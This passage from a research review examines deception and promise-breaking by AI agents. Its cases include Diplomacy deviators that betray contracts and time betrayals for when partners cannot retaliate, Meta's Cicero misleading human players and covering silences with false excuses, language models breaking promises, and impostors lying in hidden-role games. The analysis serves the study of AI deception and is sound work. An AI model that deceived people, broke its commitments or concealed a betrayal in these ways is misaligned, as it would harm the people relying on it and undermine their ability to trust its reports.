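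Random mutation was only part of the reason. When Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through the experiment, robots signalled near the food a third less often, but the light carried no less information. With fewer mutations the robots also foraged better, so more of them were at the food, and their combined flashes made up for each robot signalling less often.

A policy-gradient sender should show a similar effect, because its updates depend on how much its reward differs between messages. As the listener responds less, that difference shrinks, and so do the updates that would remove the remaining truthful information from the messages.

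### Lies that a listener can tolerate

A listener that knows how often a sender lies can always ignore the message, so in a single decision it cannot do worse on average than if it had heard nothing. It will act on the message whenever that is better than ignoring it, so a sender can lie some of the time and still influence the listener.

Garrido-Merchán gives a standard example from the theory of Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender commits to a reporting policy before learning the facts. A judge convicts any defendant who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, so without further information the judge acquits everyone. A prosecutor who wants convictions can get 30% of defendants convicted by commissioning a fully accurate investigation. The prosecutor can double that to 60% by committing instead to an investigation that reports guilt for every guilty defendant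 and for three in seven innocent ones. Half of the defendants reported as guilty are guilty, so the judge convicts them all.

With these reports, the judge reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, the same as if the judge had received no reports and acquitted everyone. Honest reports would have made every verdict right.

The prosecutor needs the commitment because, without it, reporting guilt every time would be tempting, and the judge would stop listening. An ordinary learning sender has no such commitment. Calvano and colleagues point out that the receiver in their game cannot tell when the sender is experimenting, so the sender never learns how the receiver would respond to a different policy. An opponent-shaping method such as LOLA, which accounts for how its partner will learn, might find the prosecutor's policy.

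Lies can also persist without commitment if they are rare enough. In the war game described earlier, a weak signaller can bluff because nine in ten signallers are strong, so the opponent does better to believe a defence than to test it.

In the food game, Alice would gain little from lies that Bob would tolerate. Hunger aside, a Bob who could learn and had one item in his grid would follow her directions as long as she named the right tile more than one time in five. She could therefore lie in almost 80% of rounds and he would still follow her directions, but her lies would keep him from his food no more often than random messages would.

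Honest and deceptive senders can coexist in a large population. Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, simulated 3,000 agents in three castes of different strength, loosely inspired by paper wasps. Agents signal their strength, but a weak agent can bluff to scare off rivals, and a strong one can pretend to be weak to lure them into a fight. A fight reveals their true strength, and a loser that lied forfeits more of its resources than an honest loser. With the default penalties, a winner from the strongest caste takes 75% of an honest loser's resources and all of a dishonest loser's. When an agent runs out of resources, a copy of a more successful member of its caste replaces it.

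The simulation began with 85% of agents signalling deceptively. Deception eventually disappeared under the most severe penalties, but under somewhat milder ones it persisted alongside honest signalling, at rates that differed between the castes.

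## When does breaking a promise pay, and what does punishment change?

In Clark and Kimbrough's simulation, the rules of the game punished a liar that lost a fight. Usually, though, only an agent's partners can punish it for breaking a promise, and doing so may hurt them too. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind studied this problem in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022). They built agents that made agreements, agents that broke them and agents that punished the breakers.

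### Diplomacy and its contracts

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on a map where 34 provinces are supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18 of them. All players move their units at the same time, and a unit needs support to overcome another of equal strength. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives an example in which a red unit and a blue unit both try to enter Paris, and neither gets in. If a second red unit supports the first, red takes Paris. Units can also support those of another player, so players have good reason to make deals. They negotiate before every move, but the rules do not oblige them to keep their word.

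Kramár and colleagues started with agents trained for a version of the game without messages, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. To choose a move, an agent samples candidates from a policy network and simulates what the other players might do on the same turn. A value network estimates each player's chance of winning from the resulting positions, and the agent takes the candidate with the highest average value.

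The researchers then added contracts. A contract between players i and j is a pair (Rᵢ, Rⱼ), where Rᵢ is the set of actions i may take on the next turn and Rⱼ is the same for j. A player breaks the contract by taking an action outside its own set.

Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract available is peace, under which neither player may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it, and a player can be at peace with several others at once. An agent proposes peace when it estimates from simulations that it is more likely to win with the contract than without it.

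Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract specifies every move that both players will make. Each player can offer one contract to each of the others, but can choose only one of the contracts it has offered or received. A contract takes effect if both players choose it, so an agent has to offer terms that its partner will prefer to rival offers. The agent looks for the contract that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over what each could expect without it, a criterion called the Nash bargaining solution. For example, a contract that adds 3 percentage points to each player's chance of winning scores 9, while one that adds 6 points to one player's chance and 1 to the other's scores 6.

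### What binding deals are worth

Kramár and colleagues first tested negotiators that had to keep their contracts. They mixed them with silent agents that used the same networks, and played 10,000 games for each mixture. The negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as the silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 56% more often under Mutual Proposal.

These ratios compare negotiators with the silent agents in the same games, which makes negotiating look more valuable than it was. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, so the ratio of 2.49 should belong to games with six negotiators and one silent agent. Ignoring draws, each negotiator would then win 15.6% of games and the silent agent 6.3%, compared with 14.3% each if all seven players were alike. Each negotiator therefore gained little, while the silent agent lost more than half its wins.

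Only one player can win a game of Diplomacy, so a broken promise can change who wins but can't reduce the total number of wins. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's path-planning task, by contrast, lying reduced the group's total reward.

### Two ways to break a contract

Kramár and colleagues next introduced "deviators", which negotiate exactly as the honest agents do but may break the contracts they agree to. A simple deviator picks its move as if neither side were bound by the contract, though the move may happen to comply. It can still profit, because only its partner has given up any options.

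A conditional deviator takes advantage of knowing what its partner has promised:

1. It simulates the next turn on the assumption that its partners will keep their contracts.
2. It samples moves from its ordinary policy, including moves that break its own contracts, and finds the one with the highest estimated value.
3. It finds the best move that keeps all its contracts.
4. If the unrestricted move has the higher value, it breaks its word. Otherwise it keeps it.

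Under Propose-Choose, this gives the deviator a large advantage, since the contract tells it exactly what its partner is about to do.

Simple deviators clearly outperformed honest negotiators, and conditional deviators won roughly two to three times as often as the honest agents. Their deviations were betrayals in the sense used here, because the honest agents chose their moves assuming that their partners would comply. The deviators negotiated like honest agents and decided only afterwards whether to comply. An agent that chose contracts for how profitably it could break them might do even better.

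A deviator that wins three times as often as each of six honest opponents gains less than threefold from dishonesty. The table converts this ratio of 3 into shares of games won. The study does not report these shares, which were calculated for this report and ignore draws.

| Honest baseline | Baseline's share of wins | Deviator's share, 33.3%, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| A partner it betrayed | 11.1% | 3.0 |
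| The same agent keeping its contracts | 14.3% | 2.3 |
| A member of an all-honest group | 14.3% | 2.3 |

The last two baselines are the same because the other six players are honest. By breaking its contracts, the deviator wins a third of games instead of a seventh. Its win rate is three times that of its partners partly because theirs falls. If all seven agents were deviators of the same kind, each would again win a seventh of games.

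### Refusing to deal and hitting back

Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. A "binary negotiator" responds to a broken contract by making no more deals with the agent that broke it for the rest of the game. A "sanctioning agent" goes further and tries to make the deviator lose. It ranks its moves by

Vᵢ − αVⱼ,

where Vᵢ is its own estimated chance of winning, Vⱼ is the deviator's, and α sets how much it cares about lowering the deviator's chance. The experiments used α = 1. If several agents have broken contracts with it, it subtracts the value of each.

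Suppose a sanctioning agent can either expand or attack the deviator. Expanding would give the agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator a 30% chance, while attacking would give the agent 17% and the deviator 20%. Before the betrayal, the agent would have expanded. Now it scores each move by subtracting the deviator's chance of winning from its own, so expanding scores −10 and attacking scores −3. It therefore attacks, giving up 3 percentage points of its own chance to reduce the deviator's by 10.

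Both kinds of defensive agent keep their own contracts and behave like ordinary negotiators until someone betrays them. A group of only one kind therefore keeps all the benefits of negotiation. Each agent reacts only to contracts broken with itself, so a deviator doesn't get a bad reputation among players it hasn't yet betrayed.

Refusing to deal with conditional deviators greatly reduced their advantage, but they could still win more often when there were few binary negotiators. The penalty is mild because a deviator keeps whatever it has taken and loses only later deals. Sanctioning worked better. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, a deviator won much less often than a sanctioning agent.

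With a single deviator, a ratio below 1 also means the deviator would have done better by being honest. If it wins less often than each of the other six players, it must win fewer than a seventh of games, the share it would win by keeping its contracts. With several deviators, the ratio doesn't measure what one of them would gain by keeping its contracts, because the others would still be breaking theirs.

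The conditional deviator does badly against sanctioning partly because it cannot predict the punishment. Its value network was trained on games without negotiation, and its simulations look only one turn ahead, so its estimates leave out the deals it will lose and a partner's efforts to make it lose the game. It also breaks a contract for even a slight estimated gain, which provokes its partners early in the game.

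### Waiting for the right moment

Kramár and colleagues built a "learned deviator" to test whether a more careful deviator could beat the sanctioning agents. This agent behaves honestly until it expects a large enough gain from breaking a contract and its partners seem too weak to retaliate effectively. It then acts as a conditional deviator for the rest of the game.

The immediate gain, φ, is the estimated value of the deviator's best unrestricted move minus that of its best move that keeps all its contracts. The threat of retaliation, ψ, depends on the strongest of its contract partners:

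ψ = min(Vₚ, 1 − Vᵢ − Vₚ),

where Vₚ is that partner's chance of winning after the betrayal and Vᵢ is the deviator's. The remainder, 1 − Vᵢ − Vₚ, is the combined chance of everyone else. Three invented positions show how this works.

| Deviator's chance | Strongest partner's chance | Everyone else's chance | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 35% | 5% |
| 48% | 47% | 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% |

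A partner with a 5% chance is too weak to do much harm. At 47%, the partner is strong, but it is also the deviator's only serious rival and would try to stop the deviator anyway, so the deviator loses little more by betraying it. In the last position, the partner is strong and has other opponents to deal with, so the deviator has more to lose by turning the partner against it.

The deviator breaks its first contract when φ rises above one threshold while ψ is below another. Kramár and colleagues tested a grid of threshold pairs. For each pair, they ran over 40,000 games with one learned deviator against six sanctioning agents.

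| Result with the best thresholds | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wins relative to a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts kept, across all games | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Games won, among those with a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The best deviator was therefore honest nearly all the time and betrayed no one until about four-fifths of the way through the game. Its 1.7% edge over always being honest amounts to about one extra win in 480 games. Some of that edge may be luck, because the researchers picked the thresholds that scored best and, by a simple count of wins, 40,000 games give a margin of error of about 2.8% on this ratio. They may have had a more precise estimate, but the edge was tiny either way.

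The deviator might have won many of the games behind the 53% win rate by keeping its contracts, because the thresholds select positions in which it has a good opportunity and its partners can do little about it. To measure how much betrayal helped, one would have to replay the games from the moment of betrayal with the deviator keeping its contracts.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whether a player benefits from betrayal depends on whether their patience falls below a fixed threshold. In Diplomacy, the benefit of betrayal changes during the game as partners lose units and fewer turns remain for revenge. Kramár and colleagues point out that human players also sometimes keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game. They suggest that the game's design may make this an effective way for both humans and programs to win.

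### What the agents learned, and why honesty is only nearly stable

Kramár and colleagues designed the betrayal in these agents rather than having them discover it by reinforcement learning. They froze the networks that had learned to play the game and judge positions, and wrote the protocols, negotiation methods, deviators and defences themselves. The learned deviator learned only its two thresholds, through a grid search rather than a policy gradient. Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent, by contrast, learned from its reward how to mislead its teammates. The Diplomacy study shows how much a betrayer can gain and how far punishment reduces that gain, but not whether an ordinary learner would start betraying its partners.

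It also does not show that learning agents would keep punishing. Kramár and colleagues describe a population of sanctioning agents as only near an equilibrium, because an agent can gain a little by breaking a contract at the right moment and because punishing also hurts the punisher. In the example above, the sanctioning agent gives up 3 percentage points and the deviator loses 10, so the other five players gain 13 between them without doing anything. Once the betrayal has happened, the victim would do better to focus on winning and leave the punishment to another player.

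If agents could learn from this, they might stop punishing, and frequent betrayal would become advantageous again. As betrayal increased, agents that still punished would also lose more by doing so. Bachrach and Kramár warn that cooperation could gradually decline this way. They suggest having the same agents meet over many games, or giving them a system of trust and reputation. Within a single game, the threat of sanctions works here because the designers built agents that always carry it out.

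### Was Cicero honest?

Cicero, a Diplomacy agent that Meta announced in November 2022, negotiated with people in ordinary English. In 40 online games against 82 human opponents, its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) attributes this result to controlling Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

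Cicero combined a language model with a planning system. The planner chose an "intent", a set of moves for Cicero and its partner, and the language model wrote a message to match it. For training, Bakhtin and colleagues labelled human messages with intents, using a model trained only on exchanges that seemed truthful. During play, they gave the language model the moves Cicero actually planned to make that turn. Experts judged 93% of a sample of its messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version without intents. Filters then removed some of the inconsistent messages, though Meta (2022) acknowledged that Cicero still sometimes contradicted itself.

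This design left several ways for Cicero to mislead a partner. It revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so it could make a promise that matched its plan and then change the plan before everyone moved. The planner set intents only for the current turn, and for later turns Cicero used a model that imitated human players, who often lie in this game. Another filter blocked messages that would lower the expected value of Cicero's planned move, such as a warning to the player it was about to attack.

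A year later, Park, Goldstein and colleagues challenged the claim of honesty in their 2023 survey *AI Deception*, which is separate from the 2025 work of the same name. They searched the game transcripts and found several kinds of deception. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that England believed the promise and they could attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated, because Cicero made the promise after planning the attack.

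In other cases, Cicero agreed to a demilitarised zone with England but soon proposed attacking England, and it broke a non-aggression pact with Russia. After a ten-minute outage, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This was false, but nothing in the example shows that it harmed the player, so it does not count as betrayal here.

These examples contradict a claim, which Park and colleagues attribute to M. Lewis, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. They do not show how often Cicero deceived people, because Park and colleagues selected them as examples of deception. The messages alone also do not establish what Cicero intended. It replanned constantly, so the North Sea promise could have reflected a brief change of plan, although the order of the messages makes this unlikely. The best check would be to compare each promise with Cicero's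 intent at the time it sent the message.

### Counting Cicero's broken promises

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) measured how often Cicero broke its word in 24 new games. Each game had two to four human players, who knew that an AI was playing, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. Cicero won 20 of the games. A program extracted the moves players had committed to in their messages and checked them against their final orders.

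| Sender and receiver | Messages | Apparent broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to humans | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) |
| Humans to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) |
| Humans to humans | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) |

By this count, Cicero was more honest than the people it played, but the count is unreliable. In a sample that the researchers checked, only 51% of the broken commitments flagged by the detection program were real, and the program missed 29% of the real ones. The rates are also per message rather than per promise, which favors Cicero because it sent far more messages. Per player, the counts are nearly equal, at about 1.3 broken commitments per game for each copy of Cicero and 1.4 for each human.

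The program could detect only promises about specific moves, not false offers of alliance or deceptions that built up over a long conversation, so it might well have missed the North Sea plot. The low rate is therefore compatible with the cases in Park and colleagues' survey. Cicero seems to have been largely honest about its next moves, as its designers intended, but not reliably honest about its alliances.

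The human players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. But they were poor judges of lying, and caught only five of the 45 messages between humans that the senders had marked as lies.

People also admitted to lying more to Cicero, marking 273 (5.3%) of their messages to it as lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues link this to the players' belief that Cicero did not hold grudges. That belief was reasonable, because Cicero did not model how its messages would affect its relationships later in the game. If this explanation is right, people lied more to the partner they thought less likely to punish them. However, humans had slightly fewer detected broken commitments with Cicero than with each other.

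Neither the human games nor Cicero's original 40 included a version that always told the truth, so we can't tell from them whether it gained by deceiving people. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested how much it gained by communicating at all, in 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. The best form of communication earned only 0.2 more supply centres than sending random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing as France earned 2.8 more centres than playing as Russia. Cicero's tactics probably accounted for most of its success, although people may respond to its messages differently than its copies do.

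### Silence and excuses

In the more recent *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, explains how it could betray people while rarely lying about its moves. He recalls that it usually stopped writing to a player once it had decided to attack them. The language model produced honest messages about the plan, but the value filter rejected them all because sending any would have hurt Cicero's position. Cicero also went quiet when an ally proposed a plan that was worse for it than its own.

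On the next turn, Cicero often apologised, saying that it had not seen the message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes that it picked this up from human players, who often say the same after a silence. Partners forgave it surprisingly often, as long as it did not use the excuse repeatedly on the same person, and this left Cicero better off than if it had been open with them.

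Unless Cicero had already made a promise, the silence breaks none, and a count of broken commitments would miss it. The excuse is a false report, and a partner that believes it may keep cooperating instead of retaliating. Cicero could therefore avoid punishment without waiting, as the learned deviator did, for its partners to become weak.

Whether this makes Cicero deceptive depends partly on whose intentions count. Its designers wanted it to be honest and took steps to make it so. Starace and colleagues still classify it as deceptive because they judge a system by what it leads its targets to accept, whatever its developers intended. They also point out that no one assessing the project beforehand would have flagged it as deception research. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's value model to detect offers that are likely to be deceptive.

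Zijlstra also describes a game against Diplodocus, another Meta agent, in the version of Diplomacy where players cannot talk. Diplodocus moved into one of Zijlstra's home supply centres, then appeared to make amends by repeatedly supporting Zijlstra's units when this served no tactical purpose. When Zijlstra began cooperating and left some territory exposed, Diplodocus immediately attacked. It had made no explicit promise, so the attack falls outside the definition of betrayal used here, but Zijlstra had read its moves as an offer to work together. It is unclear from the anecdote whether Diplodocus was already planning the attack when it supported Zijlstra's units.

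### Language models without special training

By 2025, general-purpose language models could play full Diplomacy from a text description of the board. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tracked the promises of four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises, and another judged whether each model's next orders kept them. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between.

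These rates can't be compared directly with Cicero's much lower ones, which were percentages of all messages rather than of promises. The models broke some kinds of promise far more often than others.

| Kind of promise | Lowest rate broken | Highest rate broken |
|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral | 10.4% | 29.9% |
| Do not attack | 18.9% | 49.3% |
| Join an attack | 59.8% | 78.1% |
| Support another unit | 65.8% | 76.0% |

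Duffy and colleagues see signs of strategy in this because the models most often broke the promises that restricted them most. Incompetence could produce much the same pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support, it has to write a correct order for the right units. The models often got support orders wrong, and the scoring counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Without a record of what each model was trying to do, we cannot tell betrayals from mistakes.

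There is little sign that breaking more promises helped. Kimi K2 scored 40.6 in the main benchmark and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.5, a difference well within the margin of error. A separate comparison suggests that staying on good terms with others may hurt a player's results. OpenAI's o3, which maintained friendly relations even when it was strong, scored 3.1 points more than Kimi K2 in games without messages but only 0.65 more when the players could negotiate. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 became reluctant to take territory from its allies. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same position and alliances, and comparing its results when it must keep its promises with its results when it can break them.

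## How do agents hide a betrayal, and how do partners learn to doubt them?

In Diplomacy, a player discovers a broken contract as soon as everyone moves, and can then retaliate. In other games, betrayal helps an agent only while its partners don't notice, so the agent has to keep their trust while working against them.

The best-known examples of concealed betrayal come from hidden-role games such as Werewolf and Among Us. Most players share a goal, but one or a few secretly work against it. Only this minority knows who is on which side. From time to time, the group can vote to remove a suspect. The majority therefore has to cooperate without knowing which partners to trust, and the minority has to pose as loyal players to avoid being voted out.

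In these games, the rules give the minority a reason to deceive. Some researchers also add a reward for misleading others. In other studies, an agent has only an ordinary reward and misleads its partner because doing so increases that reward. Results from one setup may not apply to the others.

### Crewmates and an impostor

*Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) puts five learning agents on a spaceship. Four crewmates collect fuel from rooms in the corners of the map and deposit it in the middle. One impostor can fire a short-range beam that freezes a crewmate for the rest of the game. Each agent sees only the area around it, and a player's colour does not reveal its role.

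A vote begins when a crewmate outside the beam's range sees the impostor fire, or when 200 time steps have passed since the last vote. Voting lasts 25 steps. At each step, players can accuse someone or abstain, and they see how everyone voted on the previous step. Only votes on the last step count, and a player named in at least half of the active players' votes goes to jail permanently. The crewmates win by delivering enough fuel or jailing the impostor, and the impostor wins when only one crewmate is left. Winners get 4 points and losers lose 4, with smaller rewards for handling fuel and for freezing crewmates.

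The agents have no language, but every vote before the last step is cheap talk that the other players can react to.

With a standard policy-gradient agent, all ten training runs ended with the impostor usually winning by freezing the crew. Kopparapu and colleagues then added two training aids that were unavailable during play. Each network had to predict the other players' roles from its memory, and the part that estimates future reward received the true roles. Of ten runs with these aids, each a billion steps long, five ended with the impostor winning mainly by freezing crewmates, three with the crewmates winning mainly by voting, and two with the crewmates winning mainly by refuelling.

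Kopparapu and colleagues do not regard these patterns as game-theoretic equilibria. Whichever side got ahead won so efficiently that the other had little chance to learn how to counter it. In the runs that crewmates came to dominate, they had learned early to predict who the impostor was.

Some impostors learned to freeze only isolated crewmates, which hides the attack without any false signal. In the refuelling runs, crewmates tended to work with a partner, who could serve as a witness, and the two usually voted alike.

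One recorded game includes what look like false accusations. The impostor fired at the pink crewmate and missed. The others seemed unsure which of the two had fired, and voted out the pink crewmate. The impostor then fired at the green crewmate and missed again, and green voted against the impostor at almost every step of the next vote. The impostor voted against green and later switched to blue, but the purple crewmate sided with green and the crew won. This account is an after-the-fact interpretation of a single game. An impostor benefits from the removal of any crewmate, so it could learn to vote against them without learning anything about suspicion.

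Each agent also kept the same role and the same four co-players throughout training, so the crewmates may have learned one impostor's habits rather than how to spot suspicious behaviour in general. Testing them with an impostor from another run would help settle this.

### Paying an agent to be misread

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Matthew Aitchison, Lyndon Benke and Penny Sweetser added a direct reward for deception. Their main scenario has four blue soldiers, one red and one green. The blue soldiers know the direction of a stranded general, and it takes at least two of them to drag the general to the edge of the map. Red has to find and shoot the general. Green earns points by cutting down trees and has no stake in the rescue. Only red can see which team the others belong to, and soldiers can communicate only by how they move and shoot.

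Red's bonus depends on how each action would change an observer's belief about its role. Let P(z) be the observer's current belief that red has role z, and π_z(a) the probability that a player with that role would take action a. The action multiplies the observer's belief in red's true role by

ρ = π_red(a) / Σ_z P(z) π_z(a),

and the bonus is −log ρ. It is positive when the action makes red look less like red.

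Suppose a blue soldier, judging only by team sizes, believes a stranger has a 20% chance of being red, a 20% chance of being green and a 60% chance of being blue. The action probabilities below are invented.

| Action | Probability if red, green, blue | Belief that the player is red, afterwards | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots towards the general | 50%, 5%, 5% | 71% | −1.3 |
| Walks to a tree | 10%, 60%, 10% | 10% | +0.7 |

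These probabilities depend on what the observer thinks red has seen. If a blue soldier does not know that the general is nearby, a shot in that direction reveals little about red's role. Red must therefore estimate what the other player thinks red would do in each role. A separate network learned to make this estimate during training, with the other agents' actual predictions as targets, and the researchers discarded it afterwards.

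They trained four groups of agents with the bonus for red and four without, then tested each against opponents from all eight. On a scale from −10 to 10, red averaged −7.21 points with the bonus and −8.71 without it. Under the scoring rules, this means red lost most games either way, but avoided defeat in roughly 14–19% of them with the bonus and 6–9% without. The red agents without the bonus did not learn to deceive, so the difference is roughly the benefit of deceiving over playing honestly.

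It is less certain how thoroughly red fooled the blue team. Blue players assigned an average probability of 0.617 to other players' true roles when they trained against deceptive reds, and 0.707 when they trained against ordinary ones. The researchers calculate that guessing from team sizes would score 0.659. The data do not establish their conclusion that deception left blue worse off than having no observations at all, because 0.659 is within the 0.08 margin of error on the 0.617 figure.

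Red did not learn to deceive without the bonus. The researchers suggest that deception was either less valuable than they expected or hard to learn. The scores support the second explanation, since the bonus led red to a strategy that also earned more of the ordinary reward.

Green, the one player with no interest in the conflict, surprisingly became more and more deceptive without any bonus. The researchers suspect that red was passing itself off as green, which made blue hostile to anyone who looked green. If so, green had to hide its own role to survive, and it learned to do this from ordinary reward alone.

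### Learning to accuse in English

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) let agents talk to each other in a text version of Among Us, described in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Four crewmates carry out tasks in a small grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. When someone reports a body, each survivor sends two messages of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and then all the survivors vote. The agents were copies of RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

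Winning or losing is a poor measure of whether a particular message helped, because a crewmate can vote correctly and still lose. The researchers therefore asked every living crewmate, before the discussion and after each message, whom it would vote for. A listening loss of −log p, where p is the probability a crewmate gives to the true imposter, trained each crewmate to identify the imposter. The speaking reward for a message was the change it caused in the sum of these probabilities. If three crewmates gave the true imposter probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 before a message and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 after it, the speaker's reward would be 0.5.

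The imposter received the same speaking reward with its sign reversed. Its role already gave it a reason to mislead the crew, and the researchers also rewarded it for every vote it misdirected.

Untrained models won less than 20% of games as crewmates. Crewmates trained with the full method won twice as often as those trained only on the game's rewards. The listening loss produced most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning, and the speaking reward added relatively little. When crewmates and imposters then trained against each other's earlier versions, the crew's win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

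Imposters learned to accuse other players in the same style that crewmates used against them. This sometimes worked, because crewmates who had not seen the killing tended to support what others claimed. Untrained imposters already made counter-accusations, though less often, and Sarkar and colleagues think they were probably imitating the previous speakers. It is unclear how much the lies helped the imposters, because the experiment did not include imposters that stayed silent or trained without the reversed reward.

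The crewmates often lied too, making up evidence against the real imposter, because the speaking reward depends on whether listeners move towards the right answer, not on whether the message is true. These lies help the partners who rely on them, so they are not betrayals in the sense used here. They could still make the imposter's lies harder to catch, since an invented sighting no longer identifies the speaker as the imposter.

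When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stayed silent so that only the imposter spoke, then voted out the speaker without judging its messages. This won almost every game at first, but would fail against an imposter that knew the convention. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by freezing one crewmate's policy, so that it could not learn to join in.

Language models can also play a deceptive role from instructions alone. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us with Llama 3.2 models that they prompted with their roles but did not train. A second model labelled 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, meaning vague or evasive language, and 2.2% as outright falsehoods. No type of deception predicted who won.

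Equivocation was more common in games where the group ejected more players. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to suspicion, but those games may also have had more meetings, and so more talk of every kind. Equivocation was the most common label for crewmates' statements too, so much of it may be ordinary vagueness.

### A buyer who hides its preferences

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) describes a shopping game in which nobody assigned or rewarded deception. A buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller, who knows the distance to each fruit but not the buyer's preferences, watches and then sets prices for a second apple and orange. The buyer has to buy one of them. The buyer earns the value of the two fruits it eats, minus the distance it walked and the price it paid. The seller earns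 the price. The buyer's values for an apple and an orange add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

The agents differ only in how they reason about each other:

- A naive buyer treats each choice separately and ignores the seller.
- A trusting seller assumes the buyer is naive and infers its preferences from its first choice.
- A strategic buyer predicts how a trusting seller will set prices, and chooses its first fruit accordingly.
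- A sceptical seller assumes the buyer is strategic and interprets the first choice in that light.

Suppose the apple is 2 steps away and the orange 8, and the buyer values the apple at 1 and the orange at 9. The prices below are calculated from the rules, assuming buyers always take the better option. In the study, buyers sometimes chose the worse one, which would make the differences smaller.

A naive buyer walks to the orange because its value minus the walking penalty is 9 − 8, which is better than 1 − 2 for the alternative. The trusting seller reasons that nobody would walk that far unless the orange was worth at least 8, and charges just under 8 for the next one.

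The strategic buyer takes the nearby apple, although it loses 1 point. The seller now infers only that the apple is worth between 2 and 10. If it charges m for the apple and 10 − m for the orange, it expects to earn (10 − m)(m − 1)/4, which is highest when m is 5.5. The orange therefore costs 4.5, and the buyer gets the fruit it wanted for little more than half the price.

The sceptical seller can work out that a strategic buyer would take the apple unless the orange was worth more than 9.75. It therefore learns almost nothing from seeing the buyer take the apple, and it prices both fruits at about 5.

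| Buyer and seller | First choice | Price of the orange | Buyer's total | Seller's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, trusting | Orange | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Strategic, trusting | Apple | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Strategic, sceptical | Apple | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Naive, sceptical | Orange | 9.75 | 1.75 | 0.25 |

The buyer earns 1.5 points more by deceiving the trusting seller than by being honest with it. As in the war game, comparing the buyer's points with the seller's would mean little. A sceptical seller recovers only a small part of its loss, because it can ignore a misleading choice but still does not know what the buyer prefers.

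In the last row, the buyer is honest, and the seller earns less by doubting it. The sceptical seller takes the buyer's walk to the orange as a sign of an extreme preference and charges 9.75 for the orange. That is more than the orange is worth to this buyer, who buys the apple for 0.25 instead. A trusting seller would have earned 8.

Alon and colleagues also modelled a buyer that anticipates the sceptical seller. It behaved much like the strategic buyer, with small extra tricks when the fruits were about equally far away. In the example, it has little choice, because the seller would charge the inflated price if it walked honestly to the orange. Another level of reasoning therefore gained the buyer little, while the computation grows exponentially with the number of levels.

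The strategic buyer deceives the seller but does not betray it, because it makes no report or promise. Alon and colleagues gave the buyer a model of the seller and had it calculate the best response, so it did not learn to deceive by trial and error. Their result shows that a reward-maximiser with such a model will deceive, but an ordinary learner would still have to discover a deceptive strategy, which the red soldiers failed to do without a bonus.

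### When doubt backfires

Misplaced doubt can sustain itself in a longer game. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, simulated 12 rounds in which a sender offers a receiver part of 1 unit of money. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing for that round.

A simple sender starts by offering nothing, then offers more after a rejection and less after an acceptance. A receiver that recognises this keeps rejecting until the offers are good. If the sender makes random offers, rejecting them doesn't improve later ones, so the receiver accepts anything above its minimum. A deceptive sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It first offers between 0.1 and 0.4, which a simple sender would not do, and then drops to the least the receiver will accept.

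A sceptical receiver expects this trick and rejects the low offers, which reduces the sender's advantage. It takes five rounds on average to recognise a sender that really is random, compared with two for a less sophisticated receiver, but the delay does it little harm. It does much worse with the simple sender, which opens by offering nothing. The receiver doesn't expect a deceiver to open that way, so it concludes that the offers are random and accepts most of them, and never learns that a few rejections would have raised them.

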